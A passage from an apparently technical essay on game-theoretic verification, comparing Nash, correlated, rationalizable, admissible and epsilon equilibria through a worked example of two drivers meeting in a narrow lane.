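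Dora and Emil have identical interests, but their equilibria are not interchangeable. Each wants to do whatever the other does, so a strategy works only if the player guesses the other's choice correctly. People who share a road or a control room are usually closer to Dora and Emil than to opponents at poker, so an engineer can't count on interchangeability among them.

When a game is not solvable, Nash divides its equilibria into sub-solutions, the largest groups whose strategies are interchangeable. The passing game has four. One contains only the equilibrium in which both drivers keep left, and another only the one in which both keep right. In the third, Dora is certain to stop, and in the fourth, Emil is. If the drivers agree that Dora stops, they don't need to agree on what Emil does. So the universal check requires players to agree on a sub-solution, which may be easier than agreeing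 on an exact profile.

### What people have to know about each other

Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that people play an equilibrium if each of them is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. This follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium. Dora and Emil are rational and know their own payoffs, but they crash because neither knows which side the other will take.

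Aumann and Brandenburger then ask what happens when players are unsure of each other's choices. They call a player's probabilities for the other players' actions a conjecture, and they say that a player knows something if the player gives it probability 1. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs and each knows the other's conjecture and that the other is rational. If Emil thinks that Dora might keep left, and he knows her payoffs, her conjecture and that she is rational, then keeping left must be a best response to her conjecture. The same is true of every action that either driver thinks the other might take, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

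However, the equilibrium is between the players' conjectures, so their actions can still be unsafe. Suppose Dora and Emil are each certain that the other will stop, and each knows that the other is certain of it. Their conjectures form the equilibrium in which both stop. But a driver who expects the other to stop gets 0.6 whatever she does, so she has no reason to stop. If Dora drives on along the left while Emil drives on along the right, they crash even though all the conditions of the theorem hold, because each assigned probability 1 to something false.

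With three or more players the conditions are stronger. The players' beliefs must come from a common prior, which means that they differ only because the players have observed different things. The conjectures must also be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that it is not enough for every player to know them. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and Matt can either take a certain payoff of 2 or bet that their choices will match, which pays 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. In the game's only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose at even odds, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt refuses it. In the example, the players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge and they know each other's conjectures. But Matt believes that the choices will match with probability 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. The property "Matt never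 bets" therefore fails in the example, even though it holds in every equilibrium of the game.

People might know each other's conjectures if they know what the others have seen. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who knows which statistics the salesman has seen about how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of the story. Drivers who grew up in the same country are in a similar position, since each knows what the other has seen on the roads, but strangers from different places are not. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, makes the point with Thomas Schelling's puzzle about two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but when a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's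 habits, neither place stands out.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, though a guarantee can't rely on that. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, derive Nash play by assuming that a theory predicting one definite action for each player is common knowledge before anyone acts. They regard this as a weakness of Nash equilibrium because it reveals a "strong need for coordination".

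### Correlated equilibria

A verifier who doubts that people will coordinate can require the property to hold over a wider set of behaviour than the Nash equilibria. Each wider set requires weaker assumptions about the people involved, but it also produces more false alarms, in which the verifier rejects a system that people would have used safely. The table gives the highest probability of a crash in the passing game for five such sets.

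| Behaviour the verifier covers | What it assumes about the drivers | Worst crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | They follow the same equilibrium | 0 |
| Correlated equilibria | They are rational, and their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things | 0.4 |
| Rationalizable strategies | They are rational and expect each other to be, but may guess wrongly | 1 |
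| Admissible strategies | They avoid any strategy that another never does worse than and sometimes beats | 1 |
| All permitted actions | They choose something on the list | 1 |

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player gains by departing from the action recommended to them. For example, each driver might see a sign at their own end of the lane but not the one at the other end. Both signs say "left" with probability 0.3, and both say "right" with probability 0.3. Dora's says "left" and Emil's says "right" with probability 0.2, and the reverse also has probability 0.2. If Dora's sign says "left", the probability that Emil's does too is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Her expected payoff is 0.6 if she obeys, 0.4 if she keeps right and 0.6 if she stops, so she can't gain by disobeying. The same holds for every other sign either driver might see. Both drivers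 obey, and they crash when their signs differ, which happens 40 percent of the time.

No correlated equilibrium of the game is worse than this. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, writes the conditions as linear inequalities, so finding the highest crash probability is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints. (For the same reason, he notes, correlated equilibria are simpler to compute than Nash equilibria.) Let p(L, R) be the probability that Dora keeps left and Emil keeps right, and similarly for the other pairs. A driver told to keep to one side must not gain by stopping instead, which gives four constraints:

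- Dora, told left: 0.4 p(L, L) ≥ 0.6 p(L, R)
- Dora, told right: 0.4 p(R, R) ≥ 0.6 p(R, L)
- Emil, told left: 0.4 p(L, L) ≥ 0.6 p(R, L)
- Emil, told right: 0.4 p(R, R) ≥ 0.6 p(L, R)

The crash probability is c = p(L, R) + p(R, L). Adding the four lines gives 0.8[p(L, L) + p(R, R)] ≥ 1.2c, so the drivers must pass safely at full speed with probability at least 1.5c. These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so 1.5c + c ≤ 1 and c ≤ 0.4. With the two signs, c is exactly 0.4.

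Real lanes don't have such signs, but Aumann's main theorem shows that drivers don't need them. If players have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given what they know, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. What each driver has seen on other roads can take the place of the sign.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a modest assumption. Aumann presents correlated equilibrium as a consequence of treating people as rational under uncertainty. Tan and Werlang reply that a common prior demands more coordination than any other concept they examine, and that it is most plausible when players have met beforehand and agreed on a randomising device. The objection has limited force for a verifier, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so anyone prepared to rely on the Nash check loses nothing by checking the wider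 set. But it does show that the wider set still leaves out many cases, including that of Dora and Emil, who were each certain of the wrong side and did not have a common prior.

The number 0.4 also depends heavily on how bad a crash is for the drivers. If their payoff from a crash is −10 instead of 0, the same calculation gives at most 0.4/11, or about 3.6 percent, because a driver will stop unless the other is very likely to choose the same side. A specification that allows a small probability of failure might then be met, but one that allows none will still be violated, even in a town where every driver keeps left.

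### Rationalizable strategies

Bernheim (1984) and, independently, Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what follows without a common prior if the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge. They showed that players can then choose only rationalizable strategies, which are those left after repeatedly removing every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining strategies, until no more can be removed.

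In the passing game, no action is eliminated. Keeping left is a best response to a driver who keeps left, keeping right to one who keeps right, and stopping to one who is equally likely to do either. Any combination of the three actions is possible, so the worst crash probability is 1. Dora keeps left because she expects Emil to keep left. She expects that because she thinks he expects her to keep left, and so on without end. Emil keeps right because he has the same chain of beliefs about keeping right. Both reason correctly from false beliefs about each other.

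Experience does not always lead players to the same equilibrium. Suppose Dora and Emil meet every day, and each makes the choice that would have been best against the other's choice the day before. On the first day, Dora drives on the left, Emil drives on the right, and they crash. The next day both switch sides and crash again, and the day after that they switch back. Bernheim proves that in a finite game, players who adjust in this way eventually use only rationalizable strategies, but he notes that there is no such result for Nash equilibrium.

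With three people, miscoordination can also produce actions that belong to no equilibrium. For example, a cyclist in the lane might get 1 for staying on the road if the drivers don't crash, 0 for staying there if they do, and 0.9 for riding on the verge. The drivers never crash in equilibrium, so the cyclist stays on the road in every equilibrium. But a cyclist who expects Dora to keep left and Emil to keep right will ride on the verge, and this belief is consistent with both drivers being rational. Bernheim expects this to be normal in games with more than two players and several equilibria. A verifier that checks only combinations of equilibrium strategies would therefore miss the cyclist's choice.

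Players may not follow an equilibrium even when a game has only one. Bernheim describes a two-player game whose only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. Each player also has two rationalizable strategies that are not part of any equilibrium. If both players use only those strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, each gets 3.5 on average, so they might prefer to avoid the equilibrium.

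*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* places this work in a larger dispute. Some theorists consider certain Nash equilibria implausible as agreed ways to play, and have tried to narrow the set. Bernheim and Pearce hold that the set is already too narrow, because it excludes behaviour consistent with everyone being rational. Both criticisms can apply to the same verifier, if it rejects a system because of an equilibrium nobody would choose and also misses a crash between two people who each made a reasonable guess.

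An engineer who uses the rationalizable set can at least say which assumptions about rationality the result depends on. Tan and Werlang prove that the first round of removing strategies requires only that each player be rational. The second also requires each player to believe that the others are rational, and every further round requires one more layer of such beliefs. If a property holds after the first round, the safety claim doesn't depend on what players believe about each other's rationality.

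False alarms are a serious problem for the rationalizable check. An ordinary two-way road fails it because the payoffs don't determine which side a driver should take, yet people use such roads every day by relying on a convention that the model leaves out. The problem is widespread. Bernheim shows that in a large class of games with continuous choices, such as what speed to drive at, those with more than one equilibrium always have infinitely many rationalizable strategies. He also shows that with two players, the set of rationalizable strategies shrinks to a single equilibrium if any change in what they expect of each other leads to a smaller change in their best responses. Drivers who adjust their speed only slightly to each other could meet this condition, but drivers choosing a side of the road can't, because a driver who expects the other to switch sides will do best to switch too.

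### Admissible strategies

Computer scientists who construct programs for games on graphs often use a different test of rationality. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do and strictly better in at least one case. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) calls a strategy admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Traditional synthesis assumes a hostile environment, but *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) requires the program to achieve its goal only against the other players' admissible strategies.

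An admissible strategy has to be cautious in a way that a rationalizable one does not. Bernheim illustrates this with a game suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is never worse than naming 50 and sometimes better, so 50 is not admissible. It is still rationalizable, because a player who is certain that the opponent will name 51 loses nothing by naming 50. Bernheim does not consider this choice strictly irrational, but finds that much certainty implausible. An engineer who assumes admissible behaviour gets fewer false alarms in such cases, but relies on people to guard against things they are sure won't happen.

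The approach appeals to people who can't coordinate because each player can choose a suitable strategy separately, and every combination of those choices is also a solution. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) calls such solutions rectangular. Nash's interchangeability condition applies the same requirement to equilibria, which usually don't meet it. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the method to games in which players move at the same time, as drivers in a lane do.

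All three actions in the passing game are admissible, since each is the only best response to something the other driver might do. The check therefore has to cover the crash, as it does with rationalizable strategies. If a self-driving car had to avoid a crash against every admissible choice by the other driver, its only strategy would be to stop.

### Everything people are permitted to do

The widest set contains every action that the model allows people to take, whether or not it serves their goals. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose a version of this for AI systems, including chatbots. They define a state as safe if the AI system has some policy that avoids failure for all allowable human behaviour from then on. In the calculation, a virtual adversary chooses the worst allowable human action at each step. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing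 food. Suggesting that the child put a bowl in the microwave is unsafe if the child might pick a metal one, so the chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl.

This analysis makes no assumption about coordination, and it assumes rationality only if the designers build that into the list of allowable actions. Bajcsy and Fisac let that list range from everything a person could physically do to what a person would normally do, and vary with the system's estimate of the situation. The list might exclude, for instance, a harmful action by someone who understands the consequences. Aviation engineers already state such limits when they analyse collision avoidance, by bounding the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can use.

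False alarms here can keep a system from doing its task, as when a self-driving car never leaves the garage. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that a system controlled entirely by its worst-case policy would be overcautious and of little value to its users. Their remedy is a safety filter, which lets the system pursue its task and overrides it only when the next action would leave no safe way out. In the passing game, even a car with a filter has to stop at every meeting as long as the other driver might take either side. Its payoff is then 0.6, while two drivers with a shared convention would get 1.

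Shortening the list of possible actions recovers most of what is lost. Suppose the lane is in a country where people keep left, and the engineer lists only two actions for each driver, keeping left and stopping. None of the four combinations causes a crash, so the property holds whatever the drivers expect of each other, and a self-driving car can keep left too. The guarantee now depends on the claim that nobody keeps right. An engineer can test that claim by watching drivers one at a time, without finding out what they believe about each other, but the claim becomes false when Emil arrives from abroad and keeps right.

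## What approximate equilibria add

A verifier who checks rationalizable or admissible strategies assumes less about what people know of each other. Checking epsilon-equilibria instead relaxes the assumption that each person chooses optimally, since people may settle for up to ε less than the best payoff available to them.

A larger ε admits more profiles, so the universal check becomes harder to pass and the existential check becomes easier. If a property holds in every ε-equilibrium, it also holds in every exact equilibrium. But a safe ε-equilibrium may exist in a game with no safe exact equilibrium. In the alarm game, all four combinations of actions are ε-equilibria once ε reaches 3, so the existential check then passes if any of the four is safe.

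### When no exact equilibrium exists

The universal check succeeds trivially in a game that has no equilibrium. In a mean-payoff game, play continues forever, each player receives a reward at every step, and a player's payoff is their long-run average reward (or, if the average never settles, its limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning). Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, but it may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a strategy profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every history.

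*Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) explains why with a two-player example. In a version with concrete payoffs, Fay and Gus pass control of a machine back and forth, and whoever has control can end the exchange for good. Neither player may randomise. If nobody ends the exchange, Fay gets 0 and Gus gets 3. If Fay ends it, each gets 1, and if Gus ends it, each gets 2.

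Suppose the game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium. After every history, the exchange must eventually end, because otherwise Fay would get 0 and could get 1 by ending it. Suppose Fay plans to end it at some point. If she passed control instead, Gus could get 2 by ending the exchange himself, so he must get at least 2 from there on. Since the exchange has to end, Gus must be the one who ends it. Fay would then get 2 by passing and only 1 by following her plan, so she never plans to end the exchange. But then Gus can get 3 by always passing, so nobody ends it, which contradicts the first step.

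Brice adds a Leader who makes no decisions and always gets 0. The game has no subgame-perfect equilibria, so by definition Leader's strategy guarantees a payoff above 1 in every one of them. Brice calls this problem the "temptation of chaos". A program that causes an accident on every run could pass the check in the same way if the people around it were playing a game like Fay and Gus's.

Brice and colleagues repair the definition by checking every response that is as rational as possible, which they call achaotic rational verification. If no exact equilibrium exists, the verifier raises ε to the smallest value for which an ε-equilibrium exists, and the property must hold in all the ε-equilibria at that value. Some ε always works, because every profile is an ε-equilibrium once ε is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, and they prove that every mean-payoff game has a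 smallest such ε. In the example it is 1. If Fay and Gus each end the exchange whenever they have control, Fay could gain 1 by passing and Gus could gain nothing, so this is a 1-equilibrium. No smaller ε works, because every gain in the argument above is exactly 1. Leader gets 0 in every 1-equilibrium, so the repaired check correctly rejects the claim that he gets more than 1.

The repair can still miss something if the designer has left part of the program open. The definition that Brice and colleagues gave in 2023 uses a single ε for every way of completing the program, and requires only that people have an ε-rational response to one of them. A completion with no ε-rational response then passes without being checked. Brice avoids this in his thesis by choosing ε separately for each completion.

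The smallest ε also depends on the ban on randomising. Suppose Gus always ends the exchange when he has control, and Fay ends it with a small probability p each time she has control. Gus can't do better, because if he kept passing, Fay would eventually end the exchange and he would get 1. Fay loses only p compared with always passing. So if the players can randomise, the game has ε-equilibria for every positive ε but no exact equilibrium, which means there is no smallest ε to use. A verifier can instead check whether, for some positive ε, every ε-equilibrium has the property.

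Brice shows that rational responses always exist in several other classes of game, including those in which players discount future rewards, so the ordinary and repaired checks agree there. Where the checks differ, an engineer should report the value of ε along with the result. With ε = 1, Fay counts as "as rational as possible" even though she gives up half of what she could get.

### Errors in payoffs and in choices

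A modeller who assigns a value of 0.6 to stopping in a narrow lane is guessing. The drivers may value it at 0.58 or 0.63, and they may not choose perfectly even by their own values. The verifier can allow for both errors by choosing a large enough ε.

Let uᵢ be player i's payoff in the model and vᵢ the true payoff, and suppose the two never differ by more than δ for any combination of actions. They then differ by at most δ for mixed strategies too, since expected payoffs are averages. Let τ be the profile people actually play, and suppose nobody could truly gain more than η by changing strategy alone. For any alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

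uᵢ(τ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(τ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) + δ ≤ vᵢ(τ) + η + δ ≤ uᵢ(τ) + η + 2δ.

The first and last steps each replace one payoff function with the other, which adds δ to the bound each time, and the middle step uses the assumption about people's choices. So τ is an ε-equilibrium of the model for ε = 2δ + η. If the property holds in every such ε-equilibrium, it holds for people's actual behavior.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, prove the case η = 0. They have in mind an analyst who wants to be sure not to overlook any equilibrium of the real game. They also prove a converse for pure strategies. If we raise each player's payoff in a pure ε-equilibrium by ε/2, and lower by ε/2 the payoff each player would get by deviating alone, the profile becomes an exact equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ from the model's by at most ε/2. An engineer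 who knows only that the payoffs are accurate to within δ therefore can't safely ignore any pure 2δ-equilibrium.

An ε-equilibrium in mixed strategies need not be an equilibrium of any nearby game. Mailath and colleagues give an example in which one of a player's two actions always pays 1 more than the other. A player who takes the worse action with probability ε loses only ε on average, so this can be part of an ε-equilibrium. But a small change in the payoffs can't make that action worth taking, so the player never takes it in an equilibrium of a nearby game.

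Balcan and Braverman (2018), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, use a narrower definition that leaves out such cases. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, every action that a player takes with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's. They prove that in two-player games the well-supported 2δ-equilibria are exactly the profiles that could be equilibria if each payoff were wrong by at most δ. An engineer who worries only about inaccurate payoffs can check this smaller set and get fewer false alarms. If players also occasionally make mistakes that greatly reduce their payoffs, the engineer needs the ordinary definition.

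### Epsilon in the passing game

The passing game has no risk of a crash in any exact equilibrium, but for every positive ε it has an ε-equilibrium with some risk. Suppose each driver keeps left with probability p, keeps right with probability p and otherwise stops. Dora then expects 0.6 − 0.2p from keeping to either side and 0.6 from stopping. She drives on with probability 2p, so she would gain 2p × 0.2p = 0.4p² by always stopping. The drivers crash with probability 2p², which is five times that gain. So for every ε up to 0.1, the game has an ε-equilibrium with a crash probability of 5ε. At ε = 0.1, p is 0.5, so the drivers never stop and they crash half the time.

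A lopsided version makes crashes slightly more likely. Suppose each driver keeps left with probability 3q, keeps right with probability 2q, and otherwise stops. Keeping left is then as good as stopping, and keeping right is worse than either by q. Each driver would gain 2q² by never keeping right, so ε = 2q², and they crash with probability 12q², or 6ε. This works for ε up to 0.08.

In every ε-equilibrium of the game, the crash probability is at most 6ε. To see why, let ℓ and r be the probabilities of keeping left and right, with subscripts D and E for Dora and Emil, and say that a driver leans left if ℓ ≥ 1.5r. If Emil leans left, Dora would gain at least r_D(ℓ_E − r_E) by always keeping left, which is at least r_Dℓ_E/3. In an ε-equilibrium she can't gain more than ε, so the probability that she keeps right while he keeps left is at most 3ε.

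The probability of the opposite crash, ℓ_D r_E, is also at most 3ε. If Dora leans left too, the same argument works with the drivers exchanged. If she doesn't, ℓ_D is less than 1.5r_D and r_E is at most ℓ_E/1.5, so ℓ_D r_E is at most r_Dℓ_E. The same reasoning applies if Dora leans and Emil doesn't, or if a driver leans right.

In the remaining case, neither driver leans either way. They then choose the same side at most 13/12 times as often as opposite sides. If c is the crash probability, a driver would gain at least 0.6c − 0.4 × (13/12)c = c/6 by always stopping, so c is again at most 6ε.

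The narrower definition gives much lower crash probabilities. In the first profile above, choosing either side is worse than stopping by 0.2p, so the profile is a well-supported ε-equilibrium if p = 5ε, and the drivers then crash with probability 50ε². For the values in the table, no well-supported ε-equilibrium has a higher crash probability.

| ε | Worst crash probability, ordinary ε-equilibria | Worst crash probability, well-supported ε-equilibria |
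|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 0.08 | 48% | 32% |

The second row covers a modeller whose payoffs are accurate to within 0.005. If the drivers choose perfectly by their own values, the worst crash probability is 0.5 percent. If the payoffs are exact but the drivers may lose up to 0.01 through careless choices, the worst crash probability is 6 percent. Carelessness raises it more here because drivers can occasionally make very bad choices and still lose no more than 0.01 on average.

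### Which guarantees survive a small epsilon

If the specification G ¬crash requires a crash probability of exactly zero, it holds in every equilibrium of the passing game, but for every positive ε it fails in some ε-equilibrium. If it allows a crash probability of up to 1 percent, it holds in every ε-equilibrium for ε up to 1/600.

In any finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and pure strategies, let f be a continuous measure of risk, such as the probability of a crash. Continuous means that a small change in the players' probabilities causes only a small change in f. If f is below some bound b in every exact equilibrium, including those in mixed strategies, then there is a positive ε such that f is also below b in every ε-equilibrium.

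To prove this, suppose it were false. For every n there would be a profile σⁿ that is a 1/n-equilibrium with f(σⁿ) ≥ b. The mixed strategies of a finite game form a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of these profiles converges to a profile σ. Along it,

uᵢ(σⁿ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σⁿ) + 1/n

for every player i and every alternative σ′ᵢ. Payoffs are continuous too, so in the limit uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ), which makes σ an exact equilibrium. But f(σ) is at least b, which contradicts the assumption.

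The proof needs a strict bound. A requirement that f be exactly zero leaves no margin, and the passing game shows that it can fail as soon as ε is positive. An engineer who has verified that the probability is zero in every exact equilibrium can therefore claim that it stays below any chosen positive level for a small enough ε, but not that it stays at zero.

If people never randomise, even a requirement of zero still holds when ε is small enough, because a finite game has only finitely many pure profiles. In every pure profile of the passing game that isn't an equilibrium, at least one driver could gain 0.4 or more by switching, so an ε below 0.4 adds no pure profiles. Mailath and colleagues prove a similar result for finite games played over several rounds: when ε is small enough, the pure approximate equilibria are the same as the pure subgame-perfect equilibria.

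In games that never end, the argument also requires that payoffs and risk both depend very little on the distant future. The risk that the drivers crash within ten years meets this condition, but the risk that they ever crash doesn't, because two strategy profiles can produce the same play for a million years and differ only afterwards. Temporal-logic properties that use "always" or "eventually" often fail this condition too, so an engineer can't assume that they still hold in approximate equilibria, even when ε is small.

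### Long games

The proof does not show how large the surviving ε is, and in a long game it can be tiny. Roy Radner gave an example in 1980 in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. In his model, a fixed number of firms choose their output in each of a known number of rounds, and each firm is satisfied with getting close to its best response. A cartel of any given duration is possible in an approximate equilibrium if the industry lasts long compared with the number of firms. When there are many firms compared with the number of rounds, all the approximate equilibria are close to ordinary competition.

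Mailath and colleagues illustrate the idea with a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. In the last round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both players know this, so cooperating in the round before can't lead to cooperation later. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in the only exact equilibrium outcome, both players always defect.

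Suppose each player cooperates until somebody defects and defects from then on. Defecting before the last round gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in each later round. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1. If payoffs are averaged over T rounds, this deviation adds only 1/T. With 100 rounds, cooperation throughout is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01.

Cooperation between the players may be bad for others. Suppose the players are two inspectors who cooperate by overlooking each other's shortcuts. The specification that they report shortcuts holds in every exact equilibrium, however many rounds they play, but it fails at ε = 0.01 with 100 rounds and at ε = 0.001 with 1,000 rounds. This failure may be a useful warning, since two colleagues who expect to work together for years could plausibly reach such an understanding. But in the existential check,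 allowing a small ε may lead an engineer to approve a system whose safe outcome depends on cooperation that no exact equilibrium supports.

Whether cooperation is an ε-equilibrium depends on when the player's gain is measured. Suppose the players discount future payoffs by 1 percent per round. A gain of 1 in the last of 460 rounds is worth slightly less than 0.01 at the start, so cooperation is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01 if the players evaluate their plans before the first round. But once they reach the last round, the gain from defecting is worth 1. Mailath and colleagues therefore define a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history, with the gain valued at the time of the deviation. For any ε below 1, the only pure strategies that meet this condition in the repeated game are those that always defect.

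They also describe a game without a fixed end in which the two definitions give different results for every positive ε. Two players watch a prize grow exactly as fast as they discount the future, and either can take it at any time. If both take it in the same period, they share it after a small deduction, so each would rather take it one period earlier. The gain from doing so is always the same when valued at that moment, so for small ε the players must take the prize in the first period. But when valued from the start of the game, the gain shrinks towards zero the later they plan to take the prize, so for any positive ε there are approximate equilibria in which both players wait a very long time.

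The contemporaneous definition is the right one for errors in the payoffs. Mailath and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the model. An engineer who measures gains from the start of a long game will include many profiles that no small payoff error could produce. Those profiles matter only if people commit to a plan early and don't reconsider it.

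### When approximate equilibria stay close to exact ones

Balcan and Braverman study games in which small errors in the payoffs can't move the equilibria far. They measure the distance between two mixed strategies as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. A game is (ε, Δ)-stable to perturbations if, after any change of at most ε in each payoff, every equilibrium of the changed game lies within Δ of some equilibrium of the original. They argue that without a condition of this kind, computing a model's equilibria may be little help in predicting how people will behave in the real game.

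Stability gives a safety claim an explicit margin, whereas the compactness argument shows only that some margin exists. If two players' strategies each move by at most Δ, the probability of any outcome changes by at most 2Δ. So if the risk is at most 1 percent in every exact equilibrium and the game is stable with Δ = 0.02, the risk is at most 5 percent in every equilibrium of any game within ε of the model.

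One of their examples resembles the passing game. Two people can each stay home for a guaranteed payoff of 1/2 or go to one of several meeting places. Someone who goes out gets 1 if the other person is at the same place and 0 otherwise. The game has many equilibria, including one for each meeting place. For any ε below 1/6, every well-supported ε-equilibrium lies within 2ε of one of these equilibria. A stable game can therefore have several equilibria that are far apart. An earlier version of the condition required all approximate equilibria to lie near a single exact one, which would exclude this game as well as the alarm and passing games.

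The ordinary definition of ε-equilibrium can allow much larger movements. In another of their examples, each player has one action that is always better than the other by a small amount ε₀. In the only exact equilibrium, each player always takes the better action, but in an ε-equilibrium each can take the worse one with probability ε/ε₀. If a safe action beats an unsafe one by only 0.02, an ε of 0.01 allows people to take the unsafe action half the time. A designer can reduce this risk by making the safe action clearly better for the person taking it.

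### Choosing epsilon

Choosing ε with the formula ε = 2δ + η requires empirical estimates of how inaccurate the payoffs are (δ) and how much people lose by choosing badly (η). Both are in the same units as the payoffs, so the reader can't interpret ε = 0.01 without knowing the payoff scale. If a modeller multiplies all the payoffs by 100, ε must also be multiplied by 100.

Experiments give some idea of η. Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, examined three experiments in which players could have earned more. They allowed for choices that were reasonable given what a player had had a chance to learn, even if those choices were not the best against the opponents' actual play. Average losses ranged from $0.03 to $0.64 per player, with stakes between $2 and $30. However, small losses implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the experiments.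 Measuring a small η is therefore not enough to show that people will behave almost as they do in an exact equilibrium.

Losses also vary between people. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti ran an auction for advertisements and measured how well the participants minimised regret, the amount a player could have added to their earnings by acting differently. They found a significant difference between players who valued the advertisements highly and the others. A verifier can reflect such differences by giving each player a separate ε, and the derivation above still works.

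People may also be unsure of their own payoffs. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) studies players who know only a range for each uncertain quantity and choose the action with the best worst case. These players end up in an ε-equilibrium of the game without uncertainty. Here ε is the opportunity cost of uncertainty, the extra payoff a player could get by being less uncertain while the others' actions stayed the same. The paper suggests using this connection to decide which approximate equilibria to take seriously, since a particular kind of uncertainty is usually consistent with only some of them. An engineer would then estimate what the operators don't know and calculate ε from that.

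It may be easier to leave ε open and calculate the largest value at which the property still holds. The property also holds at every smaller value, because the set of profiles grows with ε. In the passing game, a limit of 1 percent on the crash probability holds up to ε = 1/600, which is about 0.4 percent of the 0.4 that a driver gains by passing at full speed instead of stopping, and few drivers choose that carefully. If a crash gives drivers a payoff of −10 instead of 0, the worst crash probability falls from 6ε to about 0.19ε, and the limit holds up to ε = 0.053, or about 13 percent of the same gain. The engineer can then ask whether real drivers are likely to lose more than that through their choices.

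### Why a small epsilon does not cover miscoordination

When Dora keeps left and Emil keeps right, each would gain 1 by switching sides. Their profile is an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 1, and at that value every combination of actions qualifies, because payoffs in the game run from 0 to 1. The same happens in the alarm game at ε = 3. A verifier who raises ε enough to cover miscoordination in these games therefore assumes nothing about what people want.

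This is because ε limits what a player loses against the other players' actual behaviour. Dora loses nothing by her own reckoning, but her expectation of Emil is completely wrong. Suppose a player's payoffs span a range R, and the probabilities she assigns to the others' actions are within a distance d of the true ones, using Balcan and Braverman's measure of distance. Her estimate of the payoff from any strategy is then wrong by at most dR, so the strategy she thinks is best has a payoff at most 2dR below that of the best strategy. An ε of 2dR therefore covers slightly inaccurate expectations. Dora's d is 1, because she gives probability 1 to Emil's keeping left when the true probability is 0.

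An ε-equilibrium with a small ε can include rare miscoordination. Suppose that 99 percent of the drivers in a region keep left, 1 percent are visitors who keep right, and two drivers meet at random. A verifier can treat each end of the lane as one player who keeps left with probability 0.99. That player would gain only 0.0098 on average by always keeping left, so this is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01, and just under 2 percent of meetings end in a crash. This guarantee is an average over all meetings, and a visitor who meets a local driver is still certain to crash.

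Some theorists would not count such behaviour as a solution of the game. In *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, Brandl and Brandt (2023) impose three conditions on rules that select one or more strategy profiles for every game. If one of a player's actions is better than all the others whatever anyone else does, the player must sometimes take it. Adding a duplicate of an action must make no real difference. And if players use the same profile in each of two games, they must also use it when a coin toss decides, after they have chosen, which game they are playing. Only Nash equilibrium meets all three conditions exactly. A rule that comes close enough to meeting them, and doesn't depend on what the actions are called, selects only ε-equilibria.

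A theory that allows Dora and Emil to crash must therefore violate at least one of these conditions by more than a small amount. The coin-toss condition is the natural one to give up. Dora may keep left in one game because she expects Emil to keep left, and in another because she expects him to do something quite different. If a coin toss decides which game they play, she has to act on a single expectation, and keeping left may no longer make sense.

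## Changing the rules so that every equilibrium is acceptable

When a verifier finds an unsafe equilibrium, the designer can change the game. For example, the plant manager could pay operators to check the equipment, or change who reports faults to whom. Economists have long studied how to design the rules of games, and they have also had to decide whether one good equilibrium is enough.

### Partial and full implementation

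In the economists' version, the desired outcome depends on a state of the world θ that the players know and the designer doesn't. A social choice function f gives the desired outcome f(θ) for each state. The designer chooses a mechanism, which consists of the messages or actions available to each player and a rule that turns their choices into an outcome.

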